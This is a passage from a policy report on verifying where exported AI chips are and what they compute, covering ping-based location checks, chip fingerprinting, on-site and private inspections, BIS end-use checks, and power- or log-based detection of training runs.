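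The assumed signal speed also matters, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one example from the IAPS study, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. Some systems allow for such detours by having landmark servers ping each other to measure how far signals usually travel in a given time. This shrinks the circle in which the chip could be, but an owner with a private fibre line could beat the usual speed and make the chip look closer than it is. The IAPS study estimates that a private line of about 100 km would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. That is expensive for a few chips but cheap for a cluster of thousands.

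Nobody can beat a distance limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but chips in permitted locations will fail it more often than a limit based on fibre speed. The IAPS study uses ping data from the website WonderNetwork, which put the average one-way delay between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka at 4.665 ms. That delay gives a limit of 933 km at fibre speed, just short of China, and 1,400 km at vacuum speed, far enough to include Shanghai. A chip in Tokyo would fail the stricter check from Osaka, although a landmark server in Tokyo would avoid this. From limited experiments, Brass and Aarne thought such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

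### Why not use satellites or internet addresses?

Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals often don't reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake. The IAPS study describes an attack on GPS, the American satellite system, that used about $200 worth of equipment. In another demonstration, researchers steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. A data centre's owner could fake its location in the same way, by feeding false signals to its antenna. Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals, which are harder to fake and might help near borders, but the owner would still have to install an antenna.

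An internet address is even less reliable, because it identifies a network connection, not a physical place. If a chip in Shenzhen sends its traffic through a computer in Johor, the chip will appear to have a Malaysian address.

That trick fails against a timed check as long as the key stays in the chip. The computer in Johor cannot sign the random number, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the answer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip adds roughly 26 ms at fibre speed. Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners could easily route location pings through proxies, but this objection applies mainly to checks that trust the address and ignore the delay.

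### What tests have shown

Developers have demonstrated a simple way to check a chip's location remotely on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used rented Google cloud servers as reference points, so a working system may not need its own network of buildings.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested the timing part on rented machines. In two of the tests they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. They also checked whether the measurements could rule out 11 false locations.

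| Machine | Devices that gave a usable time | Result | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | Within 3,168 km of the nearest device | 9 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |

The B200's location was narrowed down the most because one device was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within 79 km of that device. The V100 had no device that close with a correct registered location. Alpay and Alpay discarded an impossibly fast reply to one device, whose registered location was evidently wrong. Landmark servers therefore need verified locations, or they will give false results for chips whose reported locations are true.

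These tests timed the host machine's replies without using a signature from the chip, and no one was trying to cheat. They show that timing can be accurate enough to distinguish between countries, but not that the whole system would withstand a smuggler.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project, now under way, to test verification checks against attackers. The project has two eight-chip H100 servers at a government-funded research institute, which will try to defeat the checks, including one meant to detect an unauthorised change of location. The results will be public even if the checks fail.

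### What it would cost

The IAPS study estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed a few dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run.

Later estimates are higher. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Developing the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, would add less than $1 million.

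Even $12.5 million would have bought only about 370 H100s at their launch price. But these figures leave out the cost of the staff who would investigate failed checks, and whether the system caught smugglers would depend largely on those staff.

### Nvidia's optional software

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately and would make it optional, according to the Reuters story carried by The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the software would time communication with Nvidia's servers and locate a chip about as well as other internet services can, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

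Nvidia presented the software as a way for data centres to monitor their chips' health, and said that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, so the company had reason to be careful. A timed check needs no access to a customer's data, but customers may still worry that Nvidia could add other functions later. Nvidia's publication of the source code for the part that customers install should help reassure them.

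The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It is free, and owners choose whether to install it. The software reports power use, temperature and faults, and a daily check, called attestation, confirms that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. But Nvidia supports attestation only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, get health monitoring without it. Nvidia doesn't mention timed location checks in its description of the release, so it is unclear whether customers can use the feature that Reuters described.

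An optional location-checking tool could help an honest owner show that its chips are where they should be, but it cannot catch a smuggler who doesn't install it. A government could require the tool as a licence condition. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports a bill to require location checks, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests for comment.

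The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, calls such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The H100 demonstration suggests that a rough check on connected chips is feasible, but "untested" is a fair description of a system that covers millions of chips and has to withstand deliberate cheating.

Someone would also have to run the landmark servers. Nvidia knows its chips best, but it could lose a customer each time it raised an alarm. For this reason, *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), in which Georgetown University's CSET compares methods, recommends a certified third party. Whoever runs the servers must also keep them secure. The IAPS study cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

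### When a chip does not answer

A chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power, so it cannot reply to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore does little to locate chips between export and installation, when many diversions happen. None of the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong could reply.

A missing reply can still be a useful warning if there is a deadline for a chip's first reply. Non-working replicas, like those in the Super Micro allegations, cannot sign a random number. If the buyer in that case had been required to connect every chip within, say, 60 days of delivery, the missing replies could have alerted the authority without an inspection visit. The authority would need a register that links each chip's identity to its owner and declared site.

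Some sites are deliberately cut off from the internet, often for security. A smuggler can also keep chips offline, because training a model requires fast connections between the chips but not an internet connection. Ping-based verification shows that such chips are missing but doesn't stop them from working.

A chip that stops responding to location checks may have been stolen or may have broken down. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary faults. The loss of 1,000 chips in one week would stand out, but a thief who took three a month could pass them off as broken.

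Even an accurate location check shows only where the chip is. Hoefer notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. If the operator rents it to a Chinese company without the required licence, the chip will still pass every location check.

### Stolen keys and fingerprints

The most serious attack is to copy the chip's secret key. A cheap computer in Johor could then sign every random number, with response times that correctly match Johor, while the real chip ran in Shenzhen.

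A chip-security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says that Nvidia stores the key on the chip's silicon, where it is very small and hard to extract. But laboratories have tools that can examine and alter circuits that small, and Nvidia did not design its protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to extract each one separately, unless a software flaw exposed many keys at once.

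*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes a chip's processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it serves as a fingerprint, which depends on both the chip and a random number, or seed, that the landmark server supplies. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. Later, the server would send one of those seeds, which the owner could not predict, and compare the resulting fingerprint with the record.

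Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for a total of 480 runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) offers some support from a different measurement. Two cards of the same model had almost identical average memory delays, but the pattern of delays across their processing units differed enough to tell them apart every time.

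These results are encouraging but come from very few chips. A real system would have to distinguish millions of chips, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive years of use, transport and changes in temperature.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but a signal takes only about 26 ms to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If an owner could make the program run 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, the 29 ms saved would let the chip answer from Shenzhen without seeming late. Tee and Happel recognise that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip. In its present form, the fingerprint is better evidence that the owner still has access to the chip than that the chip is still in Johor.

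### One data centre or a hundred small owners

Location checks work best in a large, connected data centre. An operator with 10,000 chips can change its firewall once to let them all respond, and the authority can put a landmark server nearby. If the chips stop responding, the authority knows whom to contact, and an operator that wants to buy more chips has a strong reason to cooperate.

If the same 10,000 chips belong to 100 small owners, the authority needs 100 firewall changes and 100 contacts. Universities switch clusters off during holidays, and small firms sell old servers or move offices. If 2% of sites stop responding each month for harmless reasons, one large site will cause a false alarm about once every four years, while 100 small sites will cause two a month.

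Small sites may also have slower connections. At fibre speed, an extra 10 ms of delay adds 1,000 km to the maximum possible distance. With that delay, the check could still place a chip in Johor outside China if the chip would otherwise respond in 5 ms, but it couldn't do so for a chip near Hanoi.

With a central register, the authority could look for patterns rather than having to investigate every cluster that stops responding. For example, it might find that several new companies bought from the same reseller and stopped responding in the same week, which would fit the use of front companies much better than ordinary faults.

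Small owners are also more likely to have chips that cannot take part in location checks. Alpay and Alpay note that many consumer and workstation cards lack the attestation functions of data-centre chips. A landmark server could time replies from the computer holding such a card, but could not use the manufacturer's key to confirm the card was still inside.

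## What does a physical inspection prove, and what does it cost?

An inspector can open a server and see whether a chip is inside, even if the chip is switched off, offline or unable to prove its identity electronically. A careful visit shows that particular chips were at one address on one day, but it reveals little about who uses them and nothing about where they will be next week. Although visits are cheap compared with the chips, the US government has few people to make them, and chips scattered across many sites require many more visits than chips at one large site.

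### What happens during a visit

Suppose a data centre in Johor has declared 10,000 chips in 1,250 eight-chip servers. The inspector first needs permission to enter. The buyer can grant this as a condition of the export licence, but the Malaysian government must also accept foreign officials working on its territory. Under an international agreement, the government would promise access, as governments do when they accept nuclear inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that governments may still find such visits intrusive and worry about privacy and sovereignty.

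The operator then gives the inspector an inventory of each server's serial number, rack and chips. The inspector should wait for this list before picking servers at random. If the operator learns which servers were picked before it submits the list, it can fill those racks and leave others empty.

At each chosen server, the inspector reads the printed serial number and the one stored in the chip, then has the chip sign a new random number. The signature matters most, because anyone can move a label. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that two men in the Super Micro case used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to replica servers before a government inspection. Switching on a few of those servers would have exposed the replicas. Switching servers on in a warehouse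 takes some preparation, because an eight-chip server needs more power than an ordinary socket supplies, but an inspector could also open the case or take a few servers to a data centre.

The inspector should unplug the network cable before asking the chip to sign a random number. Otherwise the server in Johor could forward the number to a chip in Shenzhen and return that chip's signature. If someone may have copied the chip's key, the inspector could compare the chip's hardware fingerprint with the manufacturer's record, with a method like the one Tee and Happel have tested on a small scale.

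Before leaving, the inspector can secure the racks with numbered seals that nobody can remove without visible damage. Scher and Thiergart also propose installing security cameras. On the next visit, the inspector can check the seals and recordings instead of counting everything again. Repairs complicate this, because staff would have to break a seal and record the reason each time they replaced a chip.

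A missing chip may be at a repair shop or in another rack, so the inspector asks for the paperwork and sets a deadline for producing it. If the explanation fails, the next steps are a full count and a criminal or administrative investigation. Electronic checks can also use the inspection's result. IETF's *geoAR* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, includes a protocol that a human auditor could use to confirm a device's location. It classes the auditor's finding as an "endorsement" rather than a result based on the device's own evidence.

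### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely need to check every chip. If 5% of the 10,000 chips are missing, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones are all present is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Checking 59 chips therefore gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Detecting smaller thefts takes larger samples, as the table shows.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Sites to visit if the chips are in 100 sites of 100 |
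|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | About 45 |
| 100 | About 300 | About 95 |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 100 |

An inspector can make 59 checks in one visit if all the chips are in one building. If the chips are spread across 100 sites, the 59 checks fall on about 45 of them, so the inspector has to make about 45 trips to learn the same thing.

An inspector can save trips by visiting fewer sites and counting every chip there, but only if the missing chips were taken from many sites. If each of 100 sites has lost five chips, a full count at any one of them will show it. But if five sites are empty and the other 95 are complete, the inspector has to visit 45 sites for a 95% chance of reaching an empty one. A smuggler who knows how the inspections work would choose to empty whole sites, so inspectors have to plan for that.

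The sample should also come from 59 different servers. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so checking all the chips in eight servers gives 64 results but not much more information than checking one chip in each server.

These figures assume that the inspector notices every missing chip in the sample. If replicas fool the inspector half the time, only 2.5% of the chips will seem to be missing, and the inspector will have to double the sample to about 120 chips.

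### Why the date should be a surprise

An owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips or set up replicas. Two sites can share one set of chips if inspectors don't visit both on the same day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, similarly objects to a bill in Congress that would accept "periodic" audits as one way to check on exported chips. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive.

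Inspectors can visit at random without visiting much more often. If they visit once a year on a fixed date, the owner only needs the chips in place on that day. If they instead give each site a 10% chance of a visit every month, they average 1.2 visits per site a year. The owner then has a 72% chance of at least one visit during the year and can't predict which months will have one.

Surprise inspections are harder abroad, where inspectors may need visas, security clearance and permission from the host government. As a compromise, that government and the operators could approve a year's visits in advance but learn which site is next only the day before. Scheduled visits are still useful for reviewing contracts and repair records, since the operator can have the right staff and documents ready.

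### The checks that BIS already makes

BIS calls its own inspections end-use checks. A pre-licence check, done before shipment, tests whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification tests whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes how a check works. A specialist looks for risky shipments in trade and licence records, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An official, usually an export control officer based abroad, visits the buyer and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the official could not complete the check.

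Notice is polite and often unavoidable, but it gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, so AI chips accounted for only some of them.

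Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New era for export enforcement likely to endure official says* gives an earlier count of 11 of these officers in nine locations. If that number hasn't changed, each officer makes about 150 checks a year, and at that rate one officer would need more than three months to visit 45 small sites. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That territory includes Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where many of the suspected smuggling routes run. BIS says it greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026.

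BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, growing by $97 million, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That implies a 2024 budget of a little under $200 million. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that 104 of the 182 extra positions went to a new office outside traditional export control. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap in resources, partly because BIS relies on outdated technology.

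Old software and weak supervision have left some checks unfinished. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS opened for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. Most exports are harmless and don't need inspection, so the ratio is less alarming than it seems.

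The poor follow-up is more worrying. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. The goods in those 23 cases were worth only $1.75 million, too little to include a large AI cluster. Another 38 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had failed to put Chinese parties with bad results on an internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny of later licence applications. BIS managers learned about the open cases from the auditors, because their software could not send reminders. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations.

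### What a host government can refuse

American officers have no police powers abroad. A host government can deny them visas, delay a visit, insist on sending an escort or keep them out of a building. The company being inspected can also refuse to let them in. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 94, or about one in seven, ended as unverified. In one of those 94, the company did not reply and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be.

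BIS can respond to a blocked check by making the company's future purchases harder. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which restricts exports to the company. After another 60 days, it would begin adding the company to the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. Checks in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. The threat probably contributed, although the end of pandemic travel restrictions must also have helped. In September 2025, BIS added 32 companies and other organisations to the Entity List for reasons that included evading end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily.

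A blacklist is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but much less of a threat to a shell company that has already delivered its chips to China and is about to close. BIS also uses the threat unevenly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to a place on the Unverified List, and specialists admitted that they should have nominated the parties in 19 others.

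### Could private auditors do it?

Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private auditing firms and require importers of AI chips to hire one. BIS could make hiring an auditor a licence condition, or let buyers skip the licence if they use an approved auditor. An auditor would visit data centres at random, check that the number of servers matched expectations and examine a few of them closely. Accounting firms, product-testing companies and manufacturers could apply for accreditation. The system doesn't exist yet, but Grunewald estimates that BIS would need only 6 to 14 people to run it.

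Grunewald calculates that if auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. That is $2.50 a year per chip, a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of dollars each chip costs.

These figures depend on the chips being in large sites. Suppose all sites are the same size, auditors choose among them at random and every visit reveals any missing chips. Then 70 visits a month can meet the standard if the million chips are in about 140 sites of around 7,000 each. If they are in 10,000 sites of 100, auditors need about 5,000 visits a month.

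At $3,000 each, those visits would cost $180 million a year, nearly as much as BIS's entire budget in 2024. The true cost would be lower because small sites would take less time to inspect. The full $180 million is less than half a percent of the chips' purchase price, so the owners could afford it, but the auditing firms would have to find and train hundreds of inspectors.

Auditors would have a conflict of interest, because the importer who pays them wants a clean report. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise firms that did not carry it out. BIS could go further and assign the auditors itself, but that would weaken one of the proposal's attractions, which is that importers can reward audit firms for finding cheaper methods.

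Official inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In a report on firearms exports, GAO found that the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, carried out some end-use checks, and that its staff had no guidance on separating potentially conflicting duties.

### CSET's comparison of five methods

In their 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's CSET compared five groups of methods for locating exported chips. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, which roughly means that an outsider can confirm the result, the location is precise enough to be useful, cheating is difficult, and the check works again later. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

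| Method | What the checker receives | Did it meet CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Direct access to the chips and the building | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | Selected chips, sent by their owner | No |
| Video inspection | Pictures of the chips and the building | No |
| Inventory management tool | Reports from software on the owner's machines | No |
| Geolocation | An estimate from satellites, network connections or signal delays | Only checks based on signal delays |

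None of the methods that failed were secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. A chip that arrives by post is clearly real, but its arrival doesn't show where it was running the week before, because a smuggler with enough time could have it sent back from China. Removing chips from working servers also interrupts the owner's business and risks damaging the chips.

Inspecting by video avoids the travel and the damage. An auditor can direct a live walkthrough, choosing which corridor to follow and which server to open, so the owner can't just play a prepared film. But the video doesn't prove where the room is. Avellar and Grunewald consider video easier to stage or manipulate than a visit, for example with AI-generated footage. Asking a chip to sign a random number during the call would help show that the chip was real, but the owner could still connect the server on screen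 to a chip somewhere else.

Inventory tools depend on the owner to install the software and connect every machine. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also estimates location from signal delays, according to *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置* (林, 2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could prove to BIS which chips they had and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025. Nvidia will also continue its on-site checks.

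The CSET researchers then compared physical inspections with ping-based checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. In no scenario did physical inspections detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

One likely reason is that inspection costs more as the number of sites grows, because inspectors have to make more visits, while a network of landmark servers costs about the same whether it checks one million chips or ten million. The network can also check each chip every day.

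But estimates from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, suggest that the two methods are closer in cost. They put the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year and private inspections at $2.5 million a year per million chips. Inspecting ten million chips would therefore cost $25 million a year, well above the cost of the network. For a million chips in large sites, inspections would cost about the same as the cheapest network or less. Using these prices in a model might make inspections the better option in some scenarios, so CSET's result is convincing for large numbers of chips or scattered sites but less so for a few big data centres.

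Detection per dollar also leaves out what a visit adds to an investigation. A ping can show that a chip has stopped responding, but an inspector can find an empty rack, copy the shipping papers and question the staff. Feldgoise says ping-based checks have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. CSET would initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

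### Using cheap checks to choose the visits

Avellar and Grunewald propose combining the methods. Timed signals would be the first check, and an anomaly would lead to a video call or a visit. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could do any of these checks. Before the sale, exporters would search company records for hidden links to blacklisted firms and compare the buyer's declared use of the chips with its actual business.

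This would mean far fewer trips to small sites. If 98 out of 100 sites respond correctly, an inspector can start with the two that don't, instead of visiting 45 at random. The inspector should still make surprise visits to a few of the 98, because a smuggler who has copied the chips' keys can make an empty site respond correctly.

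## Can outsiders tell what the chips in a data centre are doing?

Outsiders can probably tell whether a large cluster is training a model or running one for users, but not which model it is training or whether the training breaks a rule. In a 2026 test, a sensor on one chip's power cables distinguished training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time. To learn more, an inspector needs the operator to share its own records and needs a way to check them.

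### Electricity

An hourly power reading shows little more than how busy a site is, because training and inference can both keep chips busy all day. A faster meter can detect the regular drops in power use during a large training run. All the chips calculate at once and then exchange gradients, about once a second, and their power use falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. When chips run inference for users, requests start and finish at different times, so power use varies irregularly.

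Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote a program that finds this beat and follows it as it speeds up or slows down (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). They tested it on five-minute samples of simulated power readings. It detected at least 96% of the training samples and raised a false alarm on 1% of the others. The program needs at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, it detected only a third of the training samples.

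If 1% of five-minute samples give a false alarm, a site that never trains will produce about three false alarms a day, so an inspector should combine many samples before acting. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach on a full day of readings, using the most effective disguise they had found. The disguise hid training in up to 73% of the samples, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, the disguised training also needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

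The method still needs a test at a real data centre, where it could fail for several reasons. Batteries can smooth out the beat, and an operator may have installed them to help the grid. A second meter between the batteries and the chips would help. Some inference, such as processing documents in large batches, also has a regular rhythm. And if a site has permission for small training runs, the beat alone won't show that it has started a forbidden large one.

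A sensor close to the chip picks up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program identified workloads with 97% accuracy on models not used to develop it. Training stood out mainly because the chip regularly updates the model's weights, a brief phase that uses less power and never occurs in inference.

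They then disguised the training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. Their program detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a check for the weight update raised the rate to at least 98%.

A monitor can learn only what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying work from power use would be difficult against a determined state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's system. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built such a monitor from recordings of one H200 chip idling, processing prompts and generating text. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including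 training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once. The recordings are a more serious weakness. If inspectors forget to record one permitted activity, they will notice because the monitor will usually raise constant alarms. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training with no sign of a problem. Kimpson found that testing the monitor with known training exposes only some of these failures, so inspectors would need firm control of the machine during the recording.

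### Cameras and network traffic

Cameras can show whether anyone has moved a server, rerouted a cable or touched an inspector's sensor, but not what a chip is computing. The sensor's readings are much less useful if inspectors can't rule out such tampering. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tamper-proof cameras.

Outsiders can learn more about the work itself from network traffic. At each training step, a model with 100 billion weights produces 200 gigabytes of gradients, equal to about 40 billion words of text, which travel in bursts. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a description of a network for large training clusters, reports that healthy chips either send data at full speed or send nothing during these exchanges. Serving users usually creates much less traffic, but a very large model may need several racks to serve them, so heavy traffic doesn't prove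 that the chips are training a model.

Ordinary network equipment often records too little detail to separate one job from another. *SAKURAONE* (2026) studied a cluster for developing language models and could not attribute traffic to single jobs, because the switch counters added together all the traffic in one part of the network. Readings taken once a minute also smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. An operator can distinguish jobs better by combining logs from chips, network cards and switches, as *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes, but an inspector who uses those logs has to trust the operator.

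An inspector could instead install a network tap, a separate device that copies a random sample of the data itself, and compare the sample with the work the operator has declared. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to fit them. Taps between racks are easier to fit but reveal less. Neither kind lets the inspector check the declared work if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key.

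### A cloud provider's records

A cloud provider knows who rented its chips, how many, for how long and whether a fast network connected them. These records can rule out a large training run by a customer who rented too few chip-hours. Eight chips rented for 30 days provide 5,760 chip-hours, while training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million. A customer who rents 10,000 connected chips for a month gets 7.2 million chip-hours, which is enough to justify asking the customer some questions.

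The bill doesn't show what the customer did with that time. Providers could ask, and some proposals would have them keep records, verify customers' claims and sometimes enforce the rules, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include identity checks on cloud customers. The November 2026 export rule depends mostly on who the customers are, not on what they compute.

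If a customer splits a project between several providers, an authority that adds up the rentals will still need each provider to know which of its chips were used for training. A company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to keep records on it.

### Logs from the chips

Rahman and Tajdari built a program to detect AI training from nine readings already available to the owner of a machine with Nvidia chips, such as power and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together. The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. It caught between 43% and 87% of the training runs that used the most difficult disguises.

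These readings are strong evidence of what a cloud customer is doing, because the customer can change the program but normally can't change what the provider's system records. They are much weaker when the chips' owner is the one being monitored, since the owner controls that system and could falsify them. Inspectors could rely on an owner's logs only if the chip had built-in protections or if they could check the logs against a separate sensor like Gargiulo and Kulp's.

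*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute longer on each question, and they can adapt an existing model with relatively little training. A rule aimed only at large training runs would miss both, even if inspectors could detect training reliably.

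### Checking a sample of the work

The idea of checking training through sampled records goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.

1. From time to time, each chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
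3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript.
4. The inspectors and the developer repeat part of the training and check that it leads to the snapshot.

A snapshot with no matching transcript points to undeclared training. As with counting chips, a small random sample is enough to catch a large violation. If the forbidden run used 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

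Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. A dishonest developer might invent a transcript that passes the check. Repeated training also rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because small rounding differences add up, so inspectors have to decide how large a mismatch to accept. The method also depends on the chips saving accurate snapshots.

Even without snapshots, inspectors can re-run declared work to test whether it is real. Of the sources of evidence discussed here, only re-running lets inspectors check which data and settings a developer used. But it covers only the work the developer has declared, so inspectors also need to know whether that work accounts for all the computing.

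### A bookkeeping check

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and its operator declares 2 × 10²⁴ operations over 30 days. A well-run training job might use 40% of an H100's 989 trillion operations a second, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The declaration covers a fifth of this total and leaves 8 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the chips sitting idle for weeks or the work running at 8% of full speed instead of 40%.

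Inspectors can test the explanation by re-running a sample of the work. To repeat 1% of the declared work, 100 H100s would need about six days at 40% of full speed. That would show whether the work was genuine and how quickly it could have run. If it runs at 40% of full speed when inspectors repeat it, the operator has to explain why it took five times as long on site.

Power readings can show whether chips were idle, but they are a poor measure of how much work busy chips did. The energy an operation needs depends on the type of numbers, their values and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, compared honest and dishonest runs on an Nvidia A100 that used the same total energy. The dishonest runs hid work equal to up to 41% of the chip's full capacity. For the 10,000 H100s, 41% would be about 10²⁵ operations, more than the whole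 unexplained amount.

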